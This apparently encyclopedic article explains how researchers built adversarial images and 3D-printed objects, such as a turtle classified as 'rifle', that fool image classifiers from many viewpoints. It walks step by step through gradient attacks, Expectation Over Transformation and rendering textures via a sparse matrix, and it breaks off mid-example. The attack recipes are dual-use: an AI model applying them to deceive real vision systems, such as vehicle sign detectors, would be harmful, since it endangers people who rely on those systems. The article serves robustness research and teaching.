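# The 3D-printed adversarial turtle and baseball and their influence on robustness research

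## Adversarial examples and the problem of viewpoint

In October 2017, four researchers announced that they had 3D-printed a toy turtle and a baseball that a person recognises at once but that InceptionV3, Google's well-known program for labelling photographs, got wrong. It usually labelled the turtle "rifle" and often labelled the baseball "espresso". The researchers had computed each object's texture, the colour pattern on its surface, to produce that particular wrong label and keep producing it as the camera moved around the object.

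The four were Anish Athalye, a doctoral candidate; Logan Engstrom, an undergraduate; Andrew Ilyas, a master's student; and Kevin Kwok, a 2017 graduate, according to *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). They had no faculty co-author. They called themselves labsix, a play on "Course 6", MIT's name for its department of electrical engineering and computer science, according to MIT CSAIL's *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* The turtle became public on 31 October 2017 in a short post, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017). In it, labsix claimed success at every viewpoint, but the photographs in the eventual paper support a weaker claim. Later that year Ilyas, Athalye and colleagues (2017) gave a talk and demonstration at a workshop on machine learning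 and computer security. The full paper, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues' *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), appeared in July 2018 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The turtle and the baseball are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer while a person still recognises them. By 2017 researchers had been making adversarial images for about four years, but they disagreed over whether such images mattered in the physical world, where an attacker can't control the exact pixel values the model receives.

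### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. InceptionV3 takes a square of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 268,203 numbers. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, describe a network of 42 layers with fewer than 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Most layers slide small filters across the picture, multiplying and adding neighbouring values, and pass the results on. The last layers turn what remains into 1,000 scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one for each label the network knows. A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

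$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} e^{z_i}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $k$ is a label. The 1,000 probabilities add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. It has no "none of these" label, so any probability an attacker adds to "rifle" must come from the other 999 labels.

The labels come from ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs sorted by subject. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made part of it the field's standard test. The organisers gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and had people check each one against a list of 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition contained 1,431,167 labelled images. A network learns from such a set by repeatedly adjusting its parameters slightly, each time raising the probability of the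 correct label on some batch of pictures.

The usual measure of an image classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the label it rates most probable is correct. Athalye and colleagues report 78.0% for the copy of InceptionV3 that they attacked. Szegedy and colleagues had reported an error rate of 21.2% for the design, which is an accuracy of 78.8%. Both figures are averages over ordinary photographs, so they do not measure how the network behaves on an image designed to fool it.

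An attacker builds an adversarial example with the gradient, the same mathematical tool used in training. If one of the 268,203 input numbers rises by a tiny amount, the probability of "rifle" will rise or fall slightly, and calculus gives the rate. The gradient with respect to the input is the list of these rates, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes it. The attacker uses the gradient to change the picture while keeping the network's parameters fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure as taking a picture of an airplane, finding the direction that makes "cat" more probable, and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

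### The attack on a single image

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen label $l$ to the altered image $x + r$, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. For AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, they showed altered photographs that look the same as the originals but that the network labels "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective, because the direction of the change matters much more than its size. In their tests on handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but far smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks developed since 2013 have the same weakness, and *Most Convolutional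 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from it after a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

Later work mostly turned the problem round. Rather than search for the smallest change that succeeds, the attacker fixes a limit on the change and looks for the most damaging picture within it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

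The original image is $x$, the altered one is $x'$, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label that the attacker wants. The largest change to any single colour value is $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of $\epsilon = 2$ lets each value move up or down by at most two steps. Other measures of distance are possible, and whichever is chosen stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing, which is harder to write down.

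The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, sets it out in code:

1. Start with the original picture, $x' = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x')$ with respect to $x'$ and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Where a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or out of the legal range, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection". Return to step 2 until the probability stops rising.

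Athalye's example starts with a photograph of a tabby cat and tries to get it classified as "guacamole" by changing each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The program prints its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. The printed losses correspond to probabilities of about 1.5% after ten steps, 56% after twenty and 99% after a hundred. The changes are not visible in the finished picture.

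A faster method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step that moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The repeated version is stronger, and some evidence suggests it is close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at different altered pictures but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Their images were handwritten digits and very small colour photographs, and they offered the general claim as a conjecture.

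### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The cat-to-guacamole attack is targeted, meaning that it is designed to produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The distinction matters a good deal with ImageNet because many of its categories are similar, and an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Getting a turtle classified as "rifle" is much harder.

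The cat attack is also white-box, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and therefore compute its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had the same access to InceptionV3 when they designed the turtle. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the parameters or gradients and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs.

Black-box attacks are feasible largely because of transfer, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the real target. OpenAI points out that transfer defeats the obvious precaution of hiding the probabilities and releasing only the top label, because this removes the attacker's gradient without correcting the model's mistakes. Transfer is unreliable, however. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took digits that fooled one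 network every time and fed them to other networks, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. They counted any wrong answer as an error, and it is harder to make a second model give the same chosen wrong label.

### Printed pictures in front of a camera

In all of these attacks, the attacker gives the model a digital file and so controls the exact pixel values. The attacker loses that control when the image comes from a camera, because printer ink, room light, the lens and the sensor all alter the pixel values, often by more than the attack did. It was reasonable to expect these changes to destroy the perturbation.

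In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether InceptionV3 still misclassifies adversarial images after they are printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures on an ordinary office printer, photographed the sheets with a mobile phone, cropped the pictures out of the photographs and ran the classifier on them. They compared three attacks: the one-step "fast" method, a repeated version of it, and a repeated version that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives their results for randomly chosen pictures at the largest limit they printed, $\epsilon = 16$. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after printing and photographing.

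| Attack | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on adversarial photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated, least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The crude attack remained almost as effective after the pictures were printed and photographed. The targeted attack was highly effective on the digital files but much weaker on paper, and with a limit of 4 instead of 16 its destruction rate was 90.3%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the repeated methods exploit subtler patterns, which break more easily because they depend on exact pixel values. A second test, using only pictures on which the attack had succeeded with high confidence as a file, fits this explanation. The repeated attack was less effective on photographs of these pictures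 than on photographs of random ones, with the classifier's accuracy at 60.0% rather than 49.0%. Each batch held 102 pictures, and accuracy on the clean photographs alone varied from 63.7% to 79.8% between batches, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between 79.8% and 36.4% is too large for this variation to explain.

They also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed from correct to wrong. For example, it labeled a printed picture of a washing machine as a safe. This was a black-box attack through a camera, but they demonstrated it on only a handful of pictures and did not measure how often it works. The photo tests counted only whether the model still gave the correct label. Even for the targeted method, the table does not give the share of photographs that received the attacker's chosen label.

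### A camera that moves

The experiment tested almost no variation in camera position. Kurakin and colleagues held the phone roughly square to the page, in normal indoor light, and did not seek out extreme angles. Software then used QR codes at the corners of the sheet to warp the photograph so that each picture was square and at its original size. This removed most of the variation in tilt and distance before the pictures reached the classifier. In separate tests on digital image files, they tried changes in brightness and contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression, but no rotation, zoom or shift.

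*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that the prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph test on six pictures with a stronger attack that takes the photographed result into account, and in many cases accuracy falls to zero. In this test too, markers on the sheet let software correct the perspective first.

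A tiny change of view can be enough to restore the right label to an ordinary adversarial image. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, Athalye (2017) started with a cat picture that an ordinary attack had made InceptionV3 label "desktop computer". When he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, "tabby cat" became the more probable label again. On an image 299 pixels wide, this moves each edge by about a third of a pixel. The adversarial image in his step-by-step guide, a cat classified as guacamole, failed in the same way when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees.

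The way standard adversarial examples are made suggests why they often fail when the viewpoint changes. Each gradient describes how the network responds to one exact grid of pixel values, and the objective does not reward a perturbation for working on any other grid. Zooming or rotating the image recomputes each pixel as a blend of its neighbours, so the network receives a pattern that the attacker never tested. Solid objects are harder still, because parts of the surface shrink, stretch or pass out of sight as the object turns, and the attacker controls only the paint on it, not the image that the camera records.

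These failures could be reassuring, or they could reflect the fact that attackers had so far sought success only in a single view. A car or a robot takes many pictures of an object as it approaches, so if an attack works in only a few of them, the rest should correct the error. A group at the University of Illinois drew a similar conclusion from printed stop signs in July 2017. Kurakin and colleagues, however, had not allowed for the camera when they computed their perturbations. For that reason, they described their success rates as a lower bound and expected that an attacker who modelled the physical transformation would do better. Athalye and colleagues set out to model such transformations with Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), which optimises one input to succeed on average over many random changes of view.

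## The printed stop signs and the printed cat, July 2017

The University of Illinois group set out to vary the camera's position, which Kurakin and colleagues had kept almost fixed. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that an attacker can repaint a stop sign but cannot control where a passing car's camera will be. As the car approaches, the sign fills more of the frame, and the same perturbation falls on different pixels in every picture. A perturbation should therefore work only within some range of distances, and perhaps only from some angles.

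The car's control system could then correct the error with a simple rule, such as a rolling majority vote over recent frames. Lu and colleagues expected attacks to be weakest at long range, so the vote would already include many correct frames by the time the car came close enough for the perturbation to matter. If nobody could build a perturbation that works from most viewpoints, they thought there was a good chance that adversarial examples would be a curiosity with little practical impact.

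Luo, Boix and colleagues had already made a similar argument about cropping in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015). They attacked three ImageNet classifiers and then showed each one only part of the altered picture. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five most probable. AlexNet scored 78.4% on clean pictures, 0.5% on adversarial ones, and 78.0% on adversarial ones cropped to the object. They argued that a network trained on objects in many positions and sizes still recognises a cropped cat, but that this tolerance does not extend to the perturbation, so cropping weakens its effect.

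Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects the crop. They computed new perturbations for the cropped object, which again reduced AlexNet's accuracy, this time to 1.8%. Randomly shifting the crop restored it to 76.8%. They concluded that the defender can always choose a different crop at test time, but their attacker prepared for only one crop rather than a range of crops. They had also used the smallest perturbation that produces an error, which barely crosses the boundary between two labels and is easy to undo. With fixed-size perturbations that were still invisible or nearly so, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy.

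### The stop-sign experiment

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of real stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They targeted YOLO, an object detector, which finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. For 100 of the signs, they computed three attacks against YOLO: the one-step method, the repeated (iterative) method, and the original 2013 search for the smallest successful change. For 30 other signs, they computed the same attacks against a traffic-sign classifier they had trained. They printed all the clean and altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

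| Attack computed against | Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (100 signs) | Clean | 65% | 28% |
| | One step | 57% | 29% |
| | Repeated | 29% | 27% |
| | Smallest change | 34% | 33% |
| Traffic-sign classifier (30 signs) | Clean | 67% | 30% |
| | One step | 47% | 7% |
| | Repeated | 40% | 20% |
| | Smallest change | 67% | 34% |

The repeated attack on YOLO is their main evidence. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 29% of the attacked signs and 65% of the clean ones, so the attack removed more than half of the detections. At 1.5 m, it detected 27% of the attacked signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

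This comparison is weak because YOLO is poor at detecting small objects. It missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, which left few detections for an attack to remove. Even so, the perturbation did weaken with distance. If the attack had been as strong at 1.5 m as it was at 0.5 m, YOLO would have detected about 13 of the 100 attacked signs, but it detected 27.

The low clean rate does more to weaken the argument about voting, which needs the detector to be right in most of the early frames. An A4 sheet is much smaller than a road sign, so if the print filled the width of the page, viewing it from 1.5 m is like viewing a 30-inch sign from about 5.4 m. A car has to recognise a stop sign from much farther away. A vote among pictures taken at this distance would have missed most of the clean signs as well. Many of the original photographs showed distant signs, so some of the prints were probably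 poor, and the figures may understate how well YOLO detects a real sign. They still give little support to the idea that a car collects a run of correct frames before the attack takes effect.

One attack became stronger with distance. The one-step perturbations computed against the traffic-sign classifier cut YOLO's detections to 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 m and to 23% at 1.5 m. The result needs caution because the comparison at 1.5 m is between about nine detected signs and two. Lu and colleagues noted that these perturbations were coarser and so easier to make out from further away, and they concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance. If so, distance does not destroy perturbations in general, and an attacker might be able to combine several scales in one pattern.

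Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation for a single digital image, without allowing for changes of view, and then tested it at various distances. They gave the one-step method a generous limit, letting it change each colour value by 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, and reported that smaller changes worked even less well when printed. But they acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient, because it pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates, when only the confidence in "stop sign" mattered.

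They then fixed large prints of two stop signs, clean and altered, to a real sign one at a time and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They gave no detection rates for these drives, so the test is weaker evidence than the table.

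There is even less evidence on the effect of viewing angle. With the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO consistently labelled the altered sign "toilet" at one angle but labelled the clean sign correctly throughout. Lu and colleagues called this a simple experiment and planned a fuller one.

The title of their paper is more confident than its ending, where they leave open the question "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" They add that a positive answer should reveal a lot about how deep networks represent patterns internally.

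### The reply from OpenAI

Within days, the news site Quartz asked other researchers about the stop signs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the print-and-photograph experiment, replied that in these results "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the detector, which fairly describes the figures at 0.5 m. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles from the start.

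Anish Athalye, then at OpenAI, told Quartz that he had first reproduced the Illinois result "in a sense" and then wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break it. His post of 17 July 2017 showed an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat, which stopped fooling the classifier when enlarged by a factor of 1.002, and two pictures he had made in a new way. One kept its wrong label at every zoom in the range he had chosen, although he had altered only the cat's pixels. The other also withstood rotations, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. He drew these test transformations at random, so the picture could not have succeeded merely by fitting a short list of known views. Quartz described a printed version that a classifier labelled "monitor" or "desktop computer" from several angles and distances.

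The Illinois group returned to stop signs in later papers and commented on the cats in one of them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) accepted that most people would probably not notice the slight blurring of the fur in the picture made to work at different zoom levels. They objected to the picture made to work under rotation as well, where they saw obvious signs of tampering. They had identified a real drawback, because a perturbation that must work in more views generally has to be larger.

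The post also claimed more than the cats showed. Athalye presented them as a challenge to the claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. But his pictures fooled a classifier that assigned each one a single label, whereas Lu and colleagues had tested a detector that had to find a sign in a street. The cats did refute the general premise that a change of view is enough to undo an adversarial perturbation. David Forsyth, the Illinois professor who co-wrote the stop-sign paper, told Quartz that it had examined a small question and that the right conclusion was "more research is needed".

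### From five zoom levels to a random one

Athalye wrote up the method with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in the first version of the paper that later introduced the turtle. Sutskever is not an author of the final version, in which Athalye and colleagues thank him for comments on the early work. The first version compared three ways of making an adversarial image, which differ in the zoom levels used during optimisation.

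Ordinary projected gradient descent uses the picture only at its original size. A natural improvement is to choose five zoom levels in advance and maximise the target's average log-probability over them. Athalye and Sutskever used the idea of an ensemble here. A classifier that first enlarges its input by a fixed amount is in effect a new classifier, so the attacker is trying to fool five classifiers with one picture. But the average does not constrain the picture between the chosen levels, and if a 0.2% change in zoom can undo an ordinary attack, the correct label could easily return there.

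Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) replaces the fixed list of zoom levels with random draws. At each step the program picks new levels between 1x and 5x, so over hundreds of steps the draws spread across the whole range. A perturbation that works only at a few levels will fail on many of the draws, and the gradient from those draws will change it. The range is demanding because at 5x the classifier sees a patch one fifth as wide as the original, about 60 pixels across in a 299-pixel picture, and the same perturbation has to work both in that patch and in the whole picture.

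### The objective and its gradient

Let $T$ be a distribution of transformations, such as "rotate by an angle between −45° and 45°, every angle equally likely". Let $t$ be one transformation drawn from it. The attacker controls the picture $x'$, but the classifier receives $t(x')$. EOT looks for the picture with the highest average log-probability of the target label:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

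The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over all transformations, weighted by how likely each one is. If $T$ contains only the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, the formula reduces to the ordinary targeted attack.

Computing this average exactly would mean running the classifier on every possible angle, zoom and shift. The attacker can avoid that because gradient descent needs only the gradient of the average, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. Suppose first that there are $m$ possible transformations with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The average is then a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

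$$\nabla_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t_i(x')) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \, \nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t_i(x'))$$

The probabilities $p_i$ pass through the gradient unchanged because the attacker fixed them in advance and they do not depend on the picture. For a continuous range of angles or zooms the sum becomes an integral, and the same exchange holds under mild conditions. The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $n$ random draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

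$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t_j(x'))$$

Each estimate is noisy but right on average, and fresh draws at every step keep the errors from accumulating in one direction. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

Each term in the sum also has to relate the pixels the classifier receives to the pixels the attacker controls. For a flat picture, Athalye and colleagues use transformations of the form $t(x) = Ax + b$. Each pixel of a rotated or enlarged picture is a weighted blend of a few original pixels, and the matrix $A$ holds the weights. The term $b$ covers additions such as a change in brightness. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the transformed picture, the chain rule gives $A^{\top} g$ as the gradient with respect to the original. Each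 original pixel's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients at the transformed pixels it contributed to. The same reasoning applies when $t$ renders a texture on a solid shape, which is how EOT extends to the turtle.

### An example with two views

Suppose there are only two views, both equally likely, and the attacker has to choose between two candidate pictures. The target label has these probabilities:

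| | View 1 | View 2 | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.99 | 0.01 | −2.31 |
| Image B | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

An ordinary attack that uses only view 1 picks image A, since 0.99 is higher than 0.70. EOT averages the logarithms of the target's probabilities in the two views. The mean is −2.31 for A (from −0.01 and −4.61) and −0.43 for B (from −0.36 and −0.51), so EOT picks B. The target's probability in view 1 is lower for B than for A, but it is above one half in both of B's views, so the target is the most likely label in each.

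The logarithm penalises a view in which the attack nearly fails much more than it rewards a view in which the attack is already succeeding. A third picture with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 has a higher plain average than B (0.695 against 0.65), but its mean log-probability is −0.46, slightly lower than B's, so EOT still ranks B higher. This ranking is reasonable because at 0.40 another label might win in view 2.

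The gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$. For image A, this multiplies view 2's contribution by 100 and view 1's by only about 1.01, so the next step goes mostly toward improving view 2, which is failing.

### The algorithm

Athalye's step-by-step guide includes a small working version with the same tabby cat and target, "guacamole", as his ordinary attack. The transformations are rotations of up to 45° in either direction.

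1. Start with the original picture, $x' = x$.
2. Draw ten random angles and make a rotated copy of the current picture for each.
3. Run the classifier on all ten copies and average the log-probability of "guacamole".
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the pixels of $x'$, passing back through the classifier and then through the rotations.
5. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction that raises the average.
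6. Apply the same projection as in the ordinary attack, with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.
7. Go back to step 2 with ten new angles, and stop after 300 rounds.

The loss that the program prints corresponds to a typical probability for "guacamole" on the rotated copies of about 92% after 50 rounds and about 99.8% after 300. The finished picture still gets the wrong label when he rotates it by 22.5°, the rotation that had made the ordinary attack fail.

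The robust picture took thirty times as many passes through the network as the ordinary one, because it used 300 steps with ten copies each instead of 100 steps with one. Athalye also let each colour value change by up to 8, compared with 2 before. The two pictures therefore differ in the size of the perturbation as well as the method, and the guide does not separate the two effects.

Using ten copies is a compromise between speed and noise, and later work often uses more. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of samples an attack averaged per step from 5 to 20 lowered the accuracy of a model with a randomised defence by a further 5.8 percentage points at the tightest limit on the perturbation, and by about 19 points at looser ones. Averaging was a standard technique by 2024, when the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* used 100 samples.

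### A thousand images

The cats were single pictures, and a single picture might have been unusually easy to attack. The 2018 version of the paper has a much larger test on flat images. It also changes how the method keeps the altered picture close to the original. Instead of a hard limit on each colour value, Athalye and colleagues subtract a penalty for visible difference:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\big]$$

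LAB is a way of coding colours in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized, so a higher value keeps the picture closer to the original but leaves the attack less freedom. The penalty compares the two pictures after the transformation because that is how an observer sees them. The program can estimate the penalty from the same random draws as the log-probability.

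They took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, gave each a target label chosen at random, and ran EOT with the same $\lambda$ throughout. They drew each transformation evenly from these ranges:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Zoom | 0.9x to 1.4x |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Lightening or darkening, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 |
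| Shift | any position within bounds |

They then tested each finished image under 1,000 new random transformations, for a million classifications in all. Their main measure was adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. It averaged 96.4% for the altered images and 0.01% for the unaltered ones. The classifier still gave the correct label in 0.9% of the views of the altered images.

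Adversariality also varied little between images, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so few images fell far below the high mean. Under the same transformations, the classifier labelled the original photographs correctly only 70.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 36.4 points. Its errors on the altered images were therefore more consistent than its correct answers on the originals, but only the altered images had been optimised against this network over these transformations.

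This answers the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, but only for flat images, a classifier whose internals the attacker can see, and the stated ranges. Those ranges are moderate. The zoom goes up to 1.4x, compared with 5x in the first version, and a 60° rotation falls outside the tested range. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. Widening the distribution usually requires a more visible perturbation, and some distributions are impossible to satisfy. For example, if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can affect the label.

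Software also applied every zoom and rotation to the thousand images as digital files, which were never printed or photographed. Any part of a picture that stayed in the frame remained visible, whereas turning a solid object hides parts of its surface.

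## Computing the turtle's and baseball's textures through a renderer

No single photograph shows both the turtle's shell and its belly. For a classifier to label the turtle "rifle" from every side, whichever part of the texture faces the camera must be enough to produce that label.

Any one spot on a ball faces the camera in at most half of all orientations, and two spots on opposite sides never appear together. This gives the attacker a little freedom to put different patterns on the two sides. But each spot also has to work in many different surroundings, because it can move from the middle of the picture to a thin sliver at the rim, next to spots that were out of sight before.

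The attacker also edits a different kind of image from the one the classifier receives. With the cats, both were photographs, and the transformation only moved, enlarged or recoloured the pixels. An object's texture is a flat image file that a modelling program wraps around the shape, and it often looks like a set of cut-out patches. The classifier receives a view of the whole object against a background. EOT needs the gradient with respect to the texture, so the attacker has to know which texels (pixels of the texture) appear in each pixel of the view, and in what proportions.

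A photograph does not record how its pixels map to an object's surface. Athalye and colleagues compare their method with a concurrent attack on printed road signs, whose designers optimised over a fixed set of photographs taken by hand. Because a sign is flat, a simple warp links each photograph to its surface. No such simple link exists for a solid object, and taking and preparing many photographs of every new object may be impractical anyway. Athalye and colleagues instead used a renderer, a program that computes the image a camera would see of a textured 3D shape.

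### From texels to pixels

A renderer stores the shape as a mesh of small triangles. Each corner of a triangle has one position in space and another on the flat texture. For a given pose, meaning one setting of the object's rotation and position relative to the camera, the program in effect does the following for each pixel:

1. It follows the line of sight through the pixel and finds the first triangle on that line. If there is none, the pixel shows the background.
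2. It computes where on the triangle the line lands and converts this point into a position on the texture, known as the texture coordinates.
3. It reads the colour at that position, usually by blending the few nearest texels, because the position rarely falls exactly on one.

Standard renderers compute the texture coordinates on the way to the final colours. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer so that it also returned them. With the coordinates in hand, they could write the whole picture as a formula:

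$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here $x$ is the texture, and $M$ is a matrix with one row for each pixel and one column for each texel. Each row holds the weights for blending the texels into that pixel. A background pixel has a row of zeros in $M$ and gets its colour entirely from $b$, which holds the background.

The matrix $M$ is very large, but almost all of its entries are zero. InceptionV3's input has 89,401 pixels, so if the texture had 1,024 by 1,024 texels, $M$ would have about 94 billion entries. If each pixel blends four texels, fewer than 360,000 of those entries are nonzero, and a program needs to store and multiply only those. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues describe the rendering as a sparse matrix multiplication in the October 2017 version of the paper, where they first presented the turtle.

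For a fixed pose, the rendered image of the turtle depends linearly on the colours of its texture. The renderer can determine which texels appear at each pixel without using their colours. Raising a texel's red value then raises the red value of each pixel that shows it by a fixed share of the increase. The image depends on the pose in a complicated way, since a small turn can bring a flipper in front of the shell.

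This arrangement also avoids differentiating through the object's edges, the most awkward part of differentiating a renderer. As an object turns, a pixel at its edge jumps from the object's colour to the background's, and a jump has no useful gradient. The attack draws poses at random instead of optimising them, so it needs only the gradient with respect to the colours, which do not affect where the edges fall. The approach would fail for an attacker who alters the shape, as *MeshAdv* (2019) does, because $M$ would then change with the shape being optimised.

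As with the flat pictures, the transpose of the matrix carries the gradient $g$ at the rendered pixels back to the texels:

$$\nabla_x \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid Mx + b) = M^{\top} g$$

A texel hidden in a given pose has no weight in any pixel, so its gradient for that pose is zero. Each pose has its own $M$ and $b$, so the program has to call the renderer again whenever it samples a new pose.

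### Three texels in two poses

A very small case shows the whole calculation. Suppose the texture has three texels and the rendering has two pixels, all in shades of grey from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The texels are $x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.9)$. In the first pose, the object fills the picture:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1 x + b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.825 \end{pmatrix}$$

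Pixel 1 is an even blend of texels 1 and 2. Pixel 2 is mostly texel 3, with some of texel 2. Suppose the classifier's gradient at these pixels is $g_1 = (2, -1)$, so that the target becomes more probable if pixel 1 gets brighter or pixel 2 gets darker. The gradient for the texels is then:

$$M_1^{\top} g_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \times 2 \\ 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-1) \\ 0.75 \times (-1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.75 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

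Texel 2 appears in both pixels, so its gradient combines a large push towards brighter with a small one towards darker.

In the second pose, the object has turned so that only texel 1 is visible, and pixel 2 shows a mid-grey background:

$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 x + b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

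Let the pixel gradient be $g_2 = (-0.4, 3)$. The texel gradient is then $M_2^{\top} g_2 = (-0.4, 0, 0)$. The classifier is far more sensitive to pixel 2 than to pixel 1, but pixel 2 is background, which the attacker cannot paint. Its row in $M_2$ is therefore all zeros, so the 3 does not contribute to the texel gradient.

EOT averages the two texel gradients:

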